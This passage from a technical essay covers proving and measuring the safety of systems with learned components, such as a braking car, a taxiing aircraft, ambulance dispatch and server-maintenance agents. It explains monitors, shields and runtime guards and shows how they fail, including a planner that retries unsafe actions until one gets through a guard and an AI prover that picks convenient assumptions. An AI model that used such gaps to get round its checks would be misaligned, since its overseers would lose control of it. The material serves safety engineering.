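AI can also build verifiers. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. In the main track, it settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers. They want future verifiers to output a proof of each property the verifiers report as true. People could then use an AI-written verifier without having to trust its code.

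Even an ideal prover would have trouble with some networks. Most computer scientists believe that for some true properties, the length of the shortest proof grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. For a large network, such a proof might be too long for any computer to store.

When proofs become easier to produce, more of the work also shifts to checking the statement and its premises. Ammann writes that trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to examine carefully. Suppose the requirement is that the controller brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. A system whose detector never reports anything satisfies it, and a kernel would accept the proof. If an AI system can choose the assumptions as well as write the proof, it may pick assumptions that make the proof easy, as Georgescu and colleagues warn that people do. Someone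 also has to confirm that the proof applies to the version of the software that runs in the car.

For the braking car, an AI prover could quickly produce a verified controller and a new proof after every code change, but it could not define a pedestrian or determine how well the tyres grip.

### Which leaves engineers can still prove

Proof works best for leaf goals with exact terms and a manageable number of cases. In and around the braking car, this might include the following:

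| Leaf goal | What engineers can prove |
|---|---|
| The controller commands full braking within 0.1 s of a report | The program does so for every sequence of reports, if the processor runs at its stated speed |
| The controller reads the detector's messages correctly | Every message in the agreed format produces the right distance in the right units |
| A small network chooses the braking force from speed and distance | It commands full braking throughout a stated range of speeds and distances |
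| The detector reports pedestrians | Small changes to particular images leave its reports unchanged |
| Pedestrians step out at least 20.7 m ahead | Nothing |

The small network in the third row is a learned component, but it has only two inputs, both with a clear meaning. With the earlier figures, a car at speed *v* has to receive the command for full braking by the time the pedestrian is *v*² ÷ 14 + 0.2*v* metres away, which is 16.6 m at 50 km/h. The engineers can divide the speeds into narrow bands and use the longest distance in each. A verifier then checks that the network commands full braking at every shorter distance in the band. The best verifiers in 2026 settled every problem for some networks, including ones with two to six inputs. The proof takes the distance as given, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

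The policy for Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle takes 48 distance readings as input, so engineers could write an exact rule that the vehicle must turn away whenever the obstacle is closer than some limit. A verifier might be able to prove that the policy follows this rule, depending on the size of the network. Whether the vehicle then misses the obstacle also depends on its wheels and the floor, so proving that would again require a model of both.

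## Calculating with subgoals that hold only most of the time

A team that can't prove that the detector reports every pedestrian can still estimate how often it misses one. Engineers can put such an estimate on every leaf of a goal tree and calculate how often the top goal will fail. Some goals already include a probability. Government standards for the London ambulance service, for example, required an ambulance to arrive within 14 minutes in 95% of cases.

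### Goals with a measurable target

Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, attach measurable quantities to each goal. For the ambulance service, the main one is the time from the first report of an incident to the arrival of the first ambulance. Teams often compare designs by score instead, saying for example that one design satisfies the goal of fast intervention to degree 0.7. Letier and van Lamsweerde object that nobody can check such a number, even after the system is running, because it doesn't measure anything.

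Equations link these quantities to those of the subgoals. The response time is the time needed to mobilise an ambulance, plus its expected travel time, plus any delay on the way. Engineers estimate how much each part varies and calculate how often the total stays under 14 minutes. Letier and van Lamsweerde did this for three designs, using plausible but invented estimates:

| Design | Arrives within 8 minutes | Arrives within 14 minutes |
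|---|---|---|
| Paper forms and radio | 30% | 84% |
| Software takes calls and chooses ambulances; radio mobilises them | 47% | 93% |
| Software also mobilises the ambulances | 52% | 95% |
| *Target* | *50%* | *95%* |

Only the third design meets both targets, and only if it makes as few errors as the paper system. Its results drop to 45% and 90%, below those calculated for the second design, if the chance of wrongly listing an ambulance as available rises from 1% to 5%, that of wrongly listing one as unavailable from 2% to 10%, and that of a failed mobilisation from 1% to 10%. Letier and van Lamsweerde intend such models for comparing designs, not for predicting exact results, but here the ranking also depends on these three error estimates.

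### From obstacles to the top goal

*Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) extends the calculation to obstacles. Each goal has a required rate of satisfaction, say 95%, and a rate calculated from its obstacles, say 70%. The gap, here 25 percentage points, measures how far the system falls short.

The rate needs a careful definition. If 1 image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, a detector that never reports anything satisfies "if the image shows a pedestrian, the detector reports one" on 99.9% of images. Van Lamsweerde counts only the cases in which the goal's condition arises, which gives this detector a rate of zero. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, also uses the rate in the system's worst state instead of the average. A detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians by day and 97% at night then has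 a rate of 97%, even if the car rarely drives at night.

The calculation starts from the leaf obstacles. The main rules are as follows, where P stands for probability:

| Structure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Obstacle O occurs only if O1 and O2 both do | P(O) = P(O1) × P(O2) |
| Obstacle O occurs if either O1 or O2 does | P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O1)) × (1 − P(O2)) |
| Obstacle O defeats leaf goal G | P(G) = 1 − P(O) |
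| Goal G has two milestones | P(G) = P(G1) × P(G2) |
| Goal G has two cases, the first with probability c | P(G) = c × P(G1) + (1 − c) × P(G2) |

The rules that multiply the probabilities of two obstacles or two milestones assume that the two are independent. If a cause only sometimes produces its effect, engineers also multiply by the probability that it does.

Van Lamsweerde works through an ambulance example with illustrative figures:

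1. A crew is in an unfamiliar area 20% of the time, and its GPS is broken 10% of the time. When both happen, it gets lost in 95% of cases. The chance of getting lost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9%.
2. The ambulance may also get stuck in traffic (2%) or break down (0.5%). Any of the three problems almost always makes it late. The rule for alternative causes gives a 4.3% chance of arriving late.
3. The leaf goal, that a mobilised ambulance arrives in time, therefore holds in 95.7% of cases.
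4. The service allocates an ambulance in 98% of cases and mobilises it in about 99%. The top goal holds in 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.957 ≈ 92.8% of cases, 2.2 points short of the required 95%.

These rules can give wrong answers when two goals share an obstacle. Cailliau's example is the cooling system for a pool of spent nuclear fuel, where both a valve and a pump need electricity. If the power fails 4% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, each works 96% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 92.2% for the two together, but the right answer is 96%, because a single power failure stops both. Cailliau's software avoids the error by tracing each goal back to its leaf obstacles and counting each obstacle once. It can't correct for a shared cause missing from the model.

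### The Brussels ambulances

Cailliau applied the method to ambulance dispatch in Brussels, where he had worked as a volunteer medical technician. The top goal, to resolve every incident, had a required rate of 95%. The rate calculated from his estimates for 34 leaf obstacles was 6.2%.

The model had no countermeasures at this stage, so the 6.2% is the share of incidents in which everything goes to plan. A figure this low is reasonable because 17 obstacles were each enough to bring the rate below 95%, including a printer out of paper (40%) and an ambulance away from its station (33%). If these 17 are independent, the chance that none occurs is about 9%, and the remaining obstacles reduce it further. Cailliau says the 6.2% agrees with the observed rate of such ideal interventions. Crews presumably resolve most of the other incidents by improvising, for instance by asking for the address over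 the radio.

The estimates themselves are less reliable. Cailliau asked five experienced technicians for a lowest, most likely and highest figure for each obstacle. For a crew's data terminal being switched off, one technician's most likely figure was 67% and the others said 0% or 1%. Statistical data put it at 33%, outside all five ranges. All five also gave a most likely figure of 0% for a different ambulance taking a mobilisation, although crews in London had taken the wrong vehicles in 1992. *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, addresses this uncertainty about the estimates. In the thesis, Cailliau carries the ranges up the tree and weights experts by how well they do on obstacles with known rates.

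A probability also leaves out how bad a failure is. In another of Cailliau's cases, engineers analysed a lifting system for the 110-ton upper half of a medical particle accelerator. Their goal was to avoid injury, so a bruise from a 20 kg pillar counted as the same failure as being crushed by the machine. Separate goals for minor and serious injuries, each with its own required rate, would fix this.

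### Chains and backups

Suppose the braking car needs its detector, controller and brakes all to work, and each fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If the failures are independent, all three work with probability 0.999³ ≈ 0.997, so the car fails in about 3 of every 1,000 encounters.

Engineers can bound the car's failure rate without knowing how the three parts' failures are related. The car fails in 0.1% of encounters if the parts always fail together, and in 0.3%, the sum of their rates, if they never do. The true rate must lie between these, so assuming independence does little harm here. The upper bound still holds if some failures are harmless, such as missing a pedestrian 40 m away.

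Dependence between failures matters much more when one component backs up another. Suppose the car has two detectors, each of which misses 1% of pedestrians, and brakes if either reports one. If their misses are independent, both miss a given pedestrian 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, both miss the same 1%, and the second detector adds nothing. Assuming independence can therefore understate the rate of missed pedestrians by a factor of 100.

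Letier and van Lamsweerde's equations require independent leaf quantities, so they had to look for shared ones in their model of the mine pump. They found that a single water sensor both started the pump and triggered the alarm meant to warn miners if the pump failed, so a broken sensor would disable both.

### Why learned detectors miss the same people

Two detectors can have entirely separate hardware and still fail together because some pedestrians are hard for both. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children, and each detector misses 16.2% of children and 0.2% of adults, which is 1% of pedestrians overall. Suppose also that, among children and among adults, the misses of one detector are independent of the other's. Both detectors then miss

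0.05 × 0.162² + 0.95 × 0.002² ≈ 0.13%

of pedestrians. This is 13 times the figure that engineers would get by multiplying the overall rates.

Programs written by people can also have correlated failures. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

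Training gives two components further reasons to fail together. If both learn from the same photographs, their training data lacks the same kinds of pedestrian and contains the same labelling mistakes. The high miss rates for children in *Bias Behind the Wheel* suggest shared weaknesses, although they don't show that the detectors missed the same children. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared errors image by image and found that image networks with very different designs made remarkably consistent errors, while the overlap between networks' errors and people's was little more than expected by chance.

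Language models have similar overlaps in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the second model from another supplier may not reduce the overlap much.

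These studies show that independence is a poor default assumption for two pedestrian detectors, but they don't give a figure that engineers could use for a particular pair. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a lidar, should share fewer blind spots with a camera, although fog can impair both. A person makes different mistakes from a network but can also stop looking, as the operator at Tempe did.

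### Assumptions enter the sum

A rate for the car usually depends on conditions such as a dry road. Let A be the assumption and G the goal. Suppose G holds 99.99% of the time when A holds, and A holds 99% of the time. Without evidence about what happens when A fails, engineers can guarantee only

P(G) ≥ P(G given A) × P(A) = 0.9999 × 0.99 ≈ 98.99%

The possible failure rate has risen from 0.01% to just over 1%. Making the software a hundred times more reliable would raise the guarantee only to about 99.00%, while making the assumption fail a tenth as often would raise it to 99.89%.

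The car may still avoid pedestrians on many wet days. If tests show that it does so in 60% of the cases where A fails, the engineers can add 0.01 × 0.6, which raises the total to 99.59%. They have to measure this rate in the rain, because rain can weaken the brakes and obscure the camera's view at the same time.

Some assumptions have no usable probability. An engineer can use weather records to estimate how often it rains, but has little basis for estimating how often the road will differ from the training images in a way that matters. Leaving such an assumption out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it always holds.

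### How many tests a figure needs

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. This is the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, after *n* trials without a failure. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the one-in-a-million test needs about 4.7 million trials.

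The trials must also resemble actual use. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3 million in 83 hours, but these may show only a few thousand people, and consecutive images of the same person are far from independent. If the goal is to miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million, the team needs to test on about 3 million different pedestrians, in the mix of ages, clothing and weather the car will encounter.

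Aviation often aims for rates as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that testing can't establish such rates. By the same rule, the test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. They also reject combining several less reliable programs as a way around this. If two programs fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 for the pair to reach 1 in a million, so about 3,000 trials of each would be enough. But showing directly that they fail together that rarely would take about 3 million trials of the pair.

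Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Anyone confident that it will survive the million hours must have had strong reasons to believe so before the test began.

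*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet's death rate was 20% lower would take billions of miles.

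### Ways to reduce the burden

Breaking the goal down doesn't by itself reduce the number of trials. If the whole car may fail once in a million encounters, and three subgoals share this allowance equally, each subgoal needs about 9 million trials, compared with 3 million for the whole car. But some trials become much cheaper, because a team can run the detector on stored images without driving a car. A proof of the controller's program can replace its trials. The team still has to test the assembled car, because the sum of the subgoals' failure rates leaves out any interaction that is missing from the goal model.

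Evidence from before the test, such as a record with similar systems, can also help. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a component fails once in 10 million trials, and think there is a 10% chance that a design flaw makes it fail once in 100,000. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the chance of the flaw drops from 10% to 0.6%. But if the flaw would cause one failure in a million trials, the same test only lowers its chance from 10% to 7.8%. The test is much weaker evidence against flaws that cause rarer failures, so most of the confidence in a very low failure rate still comes from the engineers' original 90% estimate.

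Simulation makes millions of trials practical and lets engineers concentrate on difficult cases. If 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a child in fog, random driving would need 30 million encounters to produce 3,000 of them, but a simulator can produce them directly. If the car passes all 3,000, its failure rate with children in fog is below about 0.1%, so these cases add at most 1 in 10 million to the overall rate. This bound also assumes that the 1 in 10,000 figure is right and that the detector responds to simulated children as it does to real ones. Engineers can check both assumptions against real data, but they will have far fewer real trials than simulated ones.

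### What large driving records show

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance to test some of these rates directly. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the taxi operator Waymo, compare its cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

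This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2016, and it answers part of RAND's objection, since injuries are common enough to compare rates. Comparing death rates will still take more driving. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of recording none. Waymo reported a total of 127 million miles up to September 2025, and the same fleet would still have a 25% chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

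The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, which has to match the cities and types of road where the taxis drive. The company's own staff carried out the comparison. The result applies only to those conditions, so a record from sunny cities would be weak evidence about driving in snow.

A driving record measures how often a complete car meets the top goal. It doesn't give a failure rate for the detector, because another sensor, a cautious speed or an alert pedestrian may have prevented a crash after a miss. A maker that wants to reuse the detector in another car would need logs of the detector's misses, and would have to count even those that did no harm.

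### What retraining does to the figures

A failure rate applies only to one version of a component. When a team retrains the detector to recognise more children, the detector may start missing cyclists it used to find, even if its average performance improves. The old version's 3 million successful trials are prior evidence about the new version, not trials of it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the detector has changed.

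Driving records have the same weakness. Waymo updated its software while its cars covered the 56.7 million miles, so the record describes a series of versions. It is good evidence about how the company develops and releases software. But a new version that has driven 1 million miles contributes less than 2% of the total, and a serious fault in it could barely change the overall rate.

Without retraining, the failure figures stay valid but the known faults remain. A team that retrains can avoid some of the work of measuring the failure rate again by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images. If they disagree about a fraction *d* of the images, the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most *d*. If they agree on all of 3 million independent, representative images, *d* is below about 1 in a million at 95% confidence. A version retrained to fix a fault will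 disagree with the old one on some images, and people have to label only those to find out whether it corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

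## Contracts, shields and monitors around an unproved component

Each retraining puts the detector's measured failure rate in doubt. Engineers can rely less on that rate by surrounding the detector with simpler parts. They leave the detector unproved, set bounds on its behaviour in a contract, and prove that the car is safe as long as the detector stays within those bounds. A shield overrides actions that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe. A monitor checks during the drive whether the goals and assumptions still hold.

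### Assume-guarantee contracts

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into a part M1 that engineers can analyse and a part M2 that they can't, such as a neural network and its camera. Let P be the safety property and A an assumption about M2. The simplest rule is:

1. Any system that contains M1 and satisfies A also satisfies P.
2. M2 satisfies A.
3. Therefore M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

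In a goal model, A would be the goal assigned to M2, and the first line resembles the completeness test. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed this kind of reasoning for systems with neural networks, but left open how a contract for the network relates to the safety of the whole system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, solved this by using software to compute the weakest A, which permits every sequence of network outputs that keeps the system safe.

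Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees it has turned away from it. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and 35° of its direction. In the simplest model, distance and heading each have three bands, so the network has nine possible outputs. The software works as follows:

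1. It combines the models of the controller and the aircraft, lets the estimates take any value, and marks every violation of the two limits as an error.
2. It hides all events that the assumption may not mention.
3. It works backwards from the errors. If the aircraft can reach an error before the network gives another estimate, the earlier state also counts as an error.
4. It merges states that the visible events can't tell apart. If one of them is an error, the merged state is too.
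5. It deletes the errors and places no restriction on behaviour that never occurs in the model. What remains is the weakest assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. Only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway, and three of the network's nine possible estimates lead to one. The network can be wrong about the position as long as its estimate still leads to a left turn. Engineers can test labelled images against such rules, and the project's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

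The assumptions are also small. The simplest one has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible outputs, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. That calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### Using the assumption as a monitor

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. They instead use the assumption as a monitor that aborts the run when the network gives a forbidden estimate. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they generate a version of the assumption that uses only the estimates.

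The proof for this version no longer depends on the network's accuracy, but it does depend on the model specifying exactly how each command moves the aircraft. The monitor starts from a known position and uses the commands that the estimates produce to track where the aircraft should be. After a right turn from the centre line, for example, the next estimate must lead to a left turn. The monitor never checks the aircraft's actual position, so if a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor tracks the wrong position and the guarantee no longer applies.

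The monitor also aborts often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the errors of two versions of the network on 11,108 images. They found that the chance of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. With the error rates in their published code, an aircraft that starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead has about an 8% chance of an abort within the first two estimates.

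For the braking car, the method could produce a looser contract than the detector's leaf goal. The detector could fail to report a pedestrian 40 m ahead if it reported them by the time they were 16.6 m away. But a monitor that received only the detector's reports couldn't enforce this contract, because no model specifies when somebody will step into the road. Reporting nothing is safe only if the street is empty, so the only reports that are safe either way are ones that keep the car stopped. To let the car drive, the monitor needs other evidence that the path is clear, such as lidar readings.

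Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on software that controls physical systems, found that papers stated assumptions about perception less often alongside safety guarantees than alongside claims about feasibility or performance. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks.

### How a shield chooses which actions to block

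A shield usually acts later in the chain than TaxiNet's monitor, by checking the action that a learned agent is about to take. Many shields use a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. The steps are:

1. Model the environment as an MDP and mark the unsafe states.
2. For each state and action, calculate the chance of staying safe for the next *h* steps if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible.
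3. Allow the action if this chance is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the acceptable risk.
4. If the agent chooses a blocked action, replace it with an allowed one.

A shield relies on assumptions about its environment. Suppose a car's shield assumes that full braking takes hold within 0.1 s and decelerates the car at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the shield can let the car get as close as 15.2 m to a pedestrian before it brakes. If a wet road reduces the deceleration, the shield brakes too late.

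### Learning the shield's model while running

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that engineers know the probability of each transition in advance. Their program is given the possible transitions between states and counts how often each one happens while the agent learns. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 training episodes.

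The program estimates a range for each probability. If an action carries a risk of between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. Brorholt and colleagues use the cautious version by default, with θ at 5%. But a cautious shield can block a harmless action because the agent has never tried it, and the program then never gets the data to show that it is harmless. During training, they therefore let the agent pick a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it.

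They tested the method in five small simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, each 100 steps long. In the gravity environment, it collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The results depended strongly on how far ahead the shield looked:

| Steps ahead (*h*) | Crossroads: reward / unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward / unsafe episodes |
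|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

Without a shield, 99.2% of the final gravity episodes were unsafe. Looking further ahead made the agent safer there but also eliminated nearly all of its reward.

A θ of 5% doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. In a third environment, where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, the final share of unsafe episodes was 8.3%. The shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, so the agent can reach a state where no action meets the limit. The shield then allows any action whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available, and it mostly relied on this fallback in the aircraft environment.

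The method still assumes a finite set of states that the agent can observe, a correct list of possible steps, and probabilities that don't change over time. For a car, new tyres or the first frost would violate the last assumption. If the engineers have left out the possibility that a child runs out from behind a van, the shield assigns it zero probability.

### Checking that the system can recover

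*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a backup controller instead of a list of possible steps. The backup has an invariant set, a region of states in which it can keep the system indefinitely. The system may leave this region as long as the backup can bring it back.

Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action once and then followed the backup for *N* steps. The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The uncertainty usually grows where data are scarce. The shield computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state, large enough to contain the true state with high probability. It permits the learned action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last lies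 inside the invariant set, and otherwise it uses the backup.

If the permitted risk at each step is one in 10,000, the risks over 1,000 steps add up to at most 10%, so the theorem guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe throughout. The guarantees in the experiments ranged from 90% to 99%. The measured safety rate at the end of training was 100% on all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs per task. In one navigation task, an agent that learned from penalties instead of using a shield earned a higher return (34.2 against 22.9) but had a safety rate of zero. The shielded agent had some safety violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes became accurate.

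The theorem assumes that the system starts inside the invariant set, that its dynamics are smooth, that the Gaussian processes estimate their uncertainty correctly, and that prediction errors are approximately normally distributed. It also assumes that the backup and its invariant set are already available. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup from the simulator's own dynamics. A team working with a real robot would have to get information about the dynamics from another source.

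Hopper also shows that a shield can keep a robot safe but fail at the task. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned the full reward for that, but apparently no reward for hopping forward.

### Turning a goal tree into monitors

A goal tree lists what engineers may need to monitor, including the leaf goals, their obstacles and the domain properties. Cailliau monitors leaf obstacles, using the example of a system that measures a river's speed and depth and phones residents when a flood threatens. It can measure speed with an ultrasound sensor or a camera. The obstacles include a broken ultrasound sensor, noisy camera images, and dust that makes the depth reading inaccurate. The method has five steps:

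1. Before deployment, software turns each obstacle's formula into a small state machine that answers "true", "false" or "inconclusive". It answers "true" or "false" as soon as no later event could change the answer.
2. At each observation, the system starts a new copy of the machine and updates the unfinished copies.
3. For each state of the system, it calculates the share of finished copies that answered "true". The highest share is the obstacle's current rate.
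4. It carries these rates up the goal tree to calculate how often the top goal holds.
5. If the result is below the required rate, it switches to a better countermeasure from a list that engineers have prepared.

In a simulated run, the ultrasound sensor started failing more often at 08:26, which pushed the top goal below its required rate, so the system switched to the camera. At 09:21 noisy images had the same effect, and the system switched back to the ultrasound sensor.

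The system can also use Bayes' theorem to combine the experts' original estimates with its own observations. Suppose an expert's estimate of 2% counts for as much as 100 observations. If the obstacle then occurs in 58 of 900 new observations, the combined estimate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%.

For the braking car, the checks might look like this:

| What the tree relies on | Check during the drive | What the check can miss |
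|---|---|---|
| The camera delivers each image within 0.1 s | Time stamps | An image that arrives on time but shows only glare |
| Full braking slows the car by at least 7 m/s² | Deceleration whenever the car brakes hard | Ice that has formed since the last hard stop |
| The detector reports pedestrians in time | Distance at the first report, and comparison with a lidar | People whom both sensors miss |
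| Pedestrians step out at least 20.7 m ahead | Distance at which each person first appears | Nothing, but the alarm may come too late to stop |

The third check is the most useful for the detector. If a pedestrian was visible earlier but the detector first reports them 12 m ahead, the car can record the report as late even if it avoids a collision. But a pedestrian whom no sensor ever detects leaves no record, so the measured failure rate may be too low.

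A monitor's inputs can also be wrong, because it gets labels such as "dusty" or "pedestrian" from sensors and other software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore makes a monitor's validity depend on whether these signals correctly represent the physical state.

### False alarms, late alarms and hidden conditions

Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. At 36,000 checks an hour, the car gets a false alarm about every three hours. The engineers could require three alarms in a row before the car brakes. If false alarms are independent, this almost eliminates them, but it delays every correct alarm by 0.2 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m. If the car would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian 20.7 m ahead, the delay means it hits them at about 22 km/h.

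Monitoring a rate takes much longer. To measure an obstacle rate of 20% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, Cailliau's method needs 6,146 observations, which take an hour and 42 minutes at one per second. This is fast enough to detect a sensor that is wearing out, but too slow to detect a patch of ice. The system can react faster if it discards old observations, but with only the latest 100 it can measure the rate only to within about eight percentage points.

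Some conditions remain invisible however long the system observes them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for any guard that decides which actions to permit. Take two situations that require different decisions. Let α be the guard's risk of permitting something unsafe, 1 − β the rate at which it must permit useful actions, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its observations separate the two situations. Then

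α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose the car's sensors can't distinguish black ice from a wet road, so δ is 0. If the guard must permit 50 km/h on 99% of wet roads, β is 0.01 and α is at least 0.99. The guard will therefore permit 50 km/h on at least 99% of icy roads. More readings from the same sensors don't help. The engineers can add a sensor that distinguishes the two cases, or choose a speed that is safe in both.

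### The goals that a guard adds

A guard is another component, so engineers have to add it to the goal tree and look for its obstacles.

The fallback must be safe in the state where it takes over. When TaxiNet's monitor aborts, the aircraft may be nearly 8 m from the centre line and pointing towards the edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker to confirm that the monitored system never breaks the two limits, but their model has no command for stopping and ends at the abort. Somebody still has to show that the aircraft can stop from there without leaving the taxiway. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield avoids this gap by permitting an action only after checking that the backup can recover. The Cruise taxi's fallback was to leave the traffic lane, which was the wrong response with a person under the car.

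The guard must also work when the component fails. A monitor that relies on the detector's own confidence may raise no alarm when the detector misses a person but reports high confidence. Separate sensors help, but engineers still have to measure how often the monitor and detector fail together.

The learned component must not be able to bypass the guard, even by retrying. If a guard wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a planner that proposes ten unsafe actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved, and one that proposes 50 has a 92% chance. Wan and colleagues show that the guard can avoid this by first choosing a set of permitted actions and bounding the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The planner can then choose from the set any number of times, and engineers can retrain or replace the planner without changing the bound.

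Finally, overrides must leave the system able to do its job, which needs a goal of its own.

Suppose the braking car gets a lidar and a simple guard program that can command the brakes directly. The part of the tree that deals with detecting a pedestrian and commanding the brakes could then look like this:

- **The car commands full braking by the time a pedestrian in its path is 15.2 m away.** Refined by case into:
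  - If the detector reports the pedestrian by 16.6 m, the controller commands full braking within 0.1 s. *Requirement* on the controller.
  - If the detector doesn't, the guard commands full braking instead. AND-refined into:
    - The lidar detects the pedestrian by 16.6 m, even though the detector has missed them. *Expectation* on the lidar.
    - The guard commands full braking within 0.1 s of the lidar's signal, and no other software can cancel the command. *Requirement* on the guard.

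Two more goals belong elsewhere in the tree:

- The guard brakes needlessly no more than once in 10,000 km. *Requirement* on the guard.
- Vehicles behind leave enough room for the car to brake fully. *Expectation* on other drivers.

Engineers may be able to prove the timing of the controller and the guard. They have to test the lidar on people whom the detector misses, because it may detect a much smaller share of them than of pedestrians overall. They also need road tests to check the limit on needless braking, since a lidar may respond to a plastic bag or a bollard on a bend.

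The makers could reduce needless braking by letting the guard wait until the obstacle is 10 m away. But if the obstacle is a pedestrian the detector has missed, the car would hit them at about 34 km/h. Driving at 30 km/h near crossings would avoid this compromise, because the car could stop for a pedestrian detected 10 m away.

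## Goal models for language-model agents

Engineers can put a guard around the braking car's detector because the detector has one job and one output. A language-model agent is harder to divide up because one general model reads a request, plans the work, calls tools such as a command line or a web search, reads the results and decides what to do next.

### One model for many leaf goals

Suppose a company has an agent maintain its servers. A goal model might contain leaf goals for interpreting error logs, choosing commands and asking a person before doing anything risky. In the car, different components are responsible for leaves like these, so engineers can test and replace them one at a time, but in the agent a single language model is responsible for all three. If it misreads a log, it may choose the wrong command and also fail to ask a person first, so engineers can't treat the failures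 of these leaves as independent. Repairing one leaf can also damage the others, because a new prompt or more training can change how the model handles all of them.

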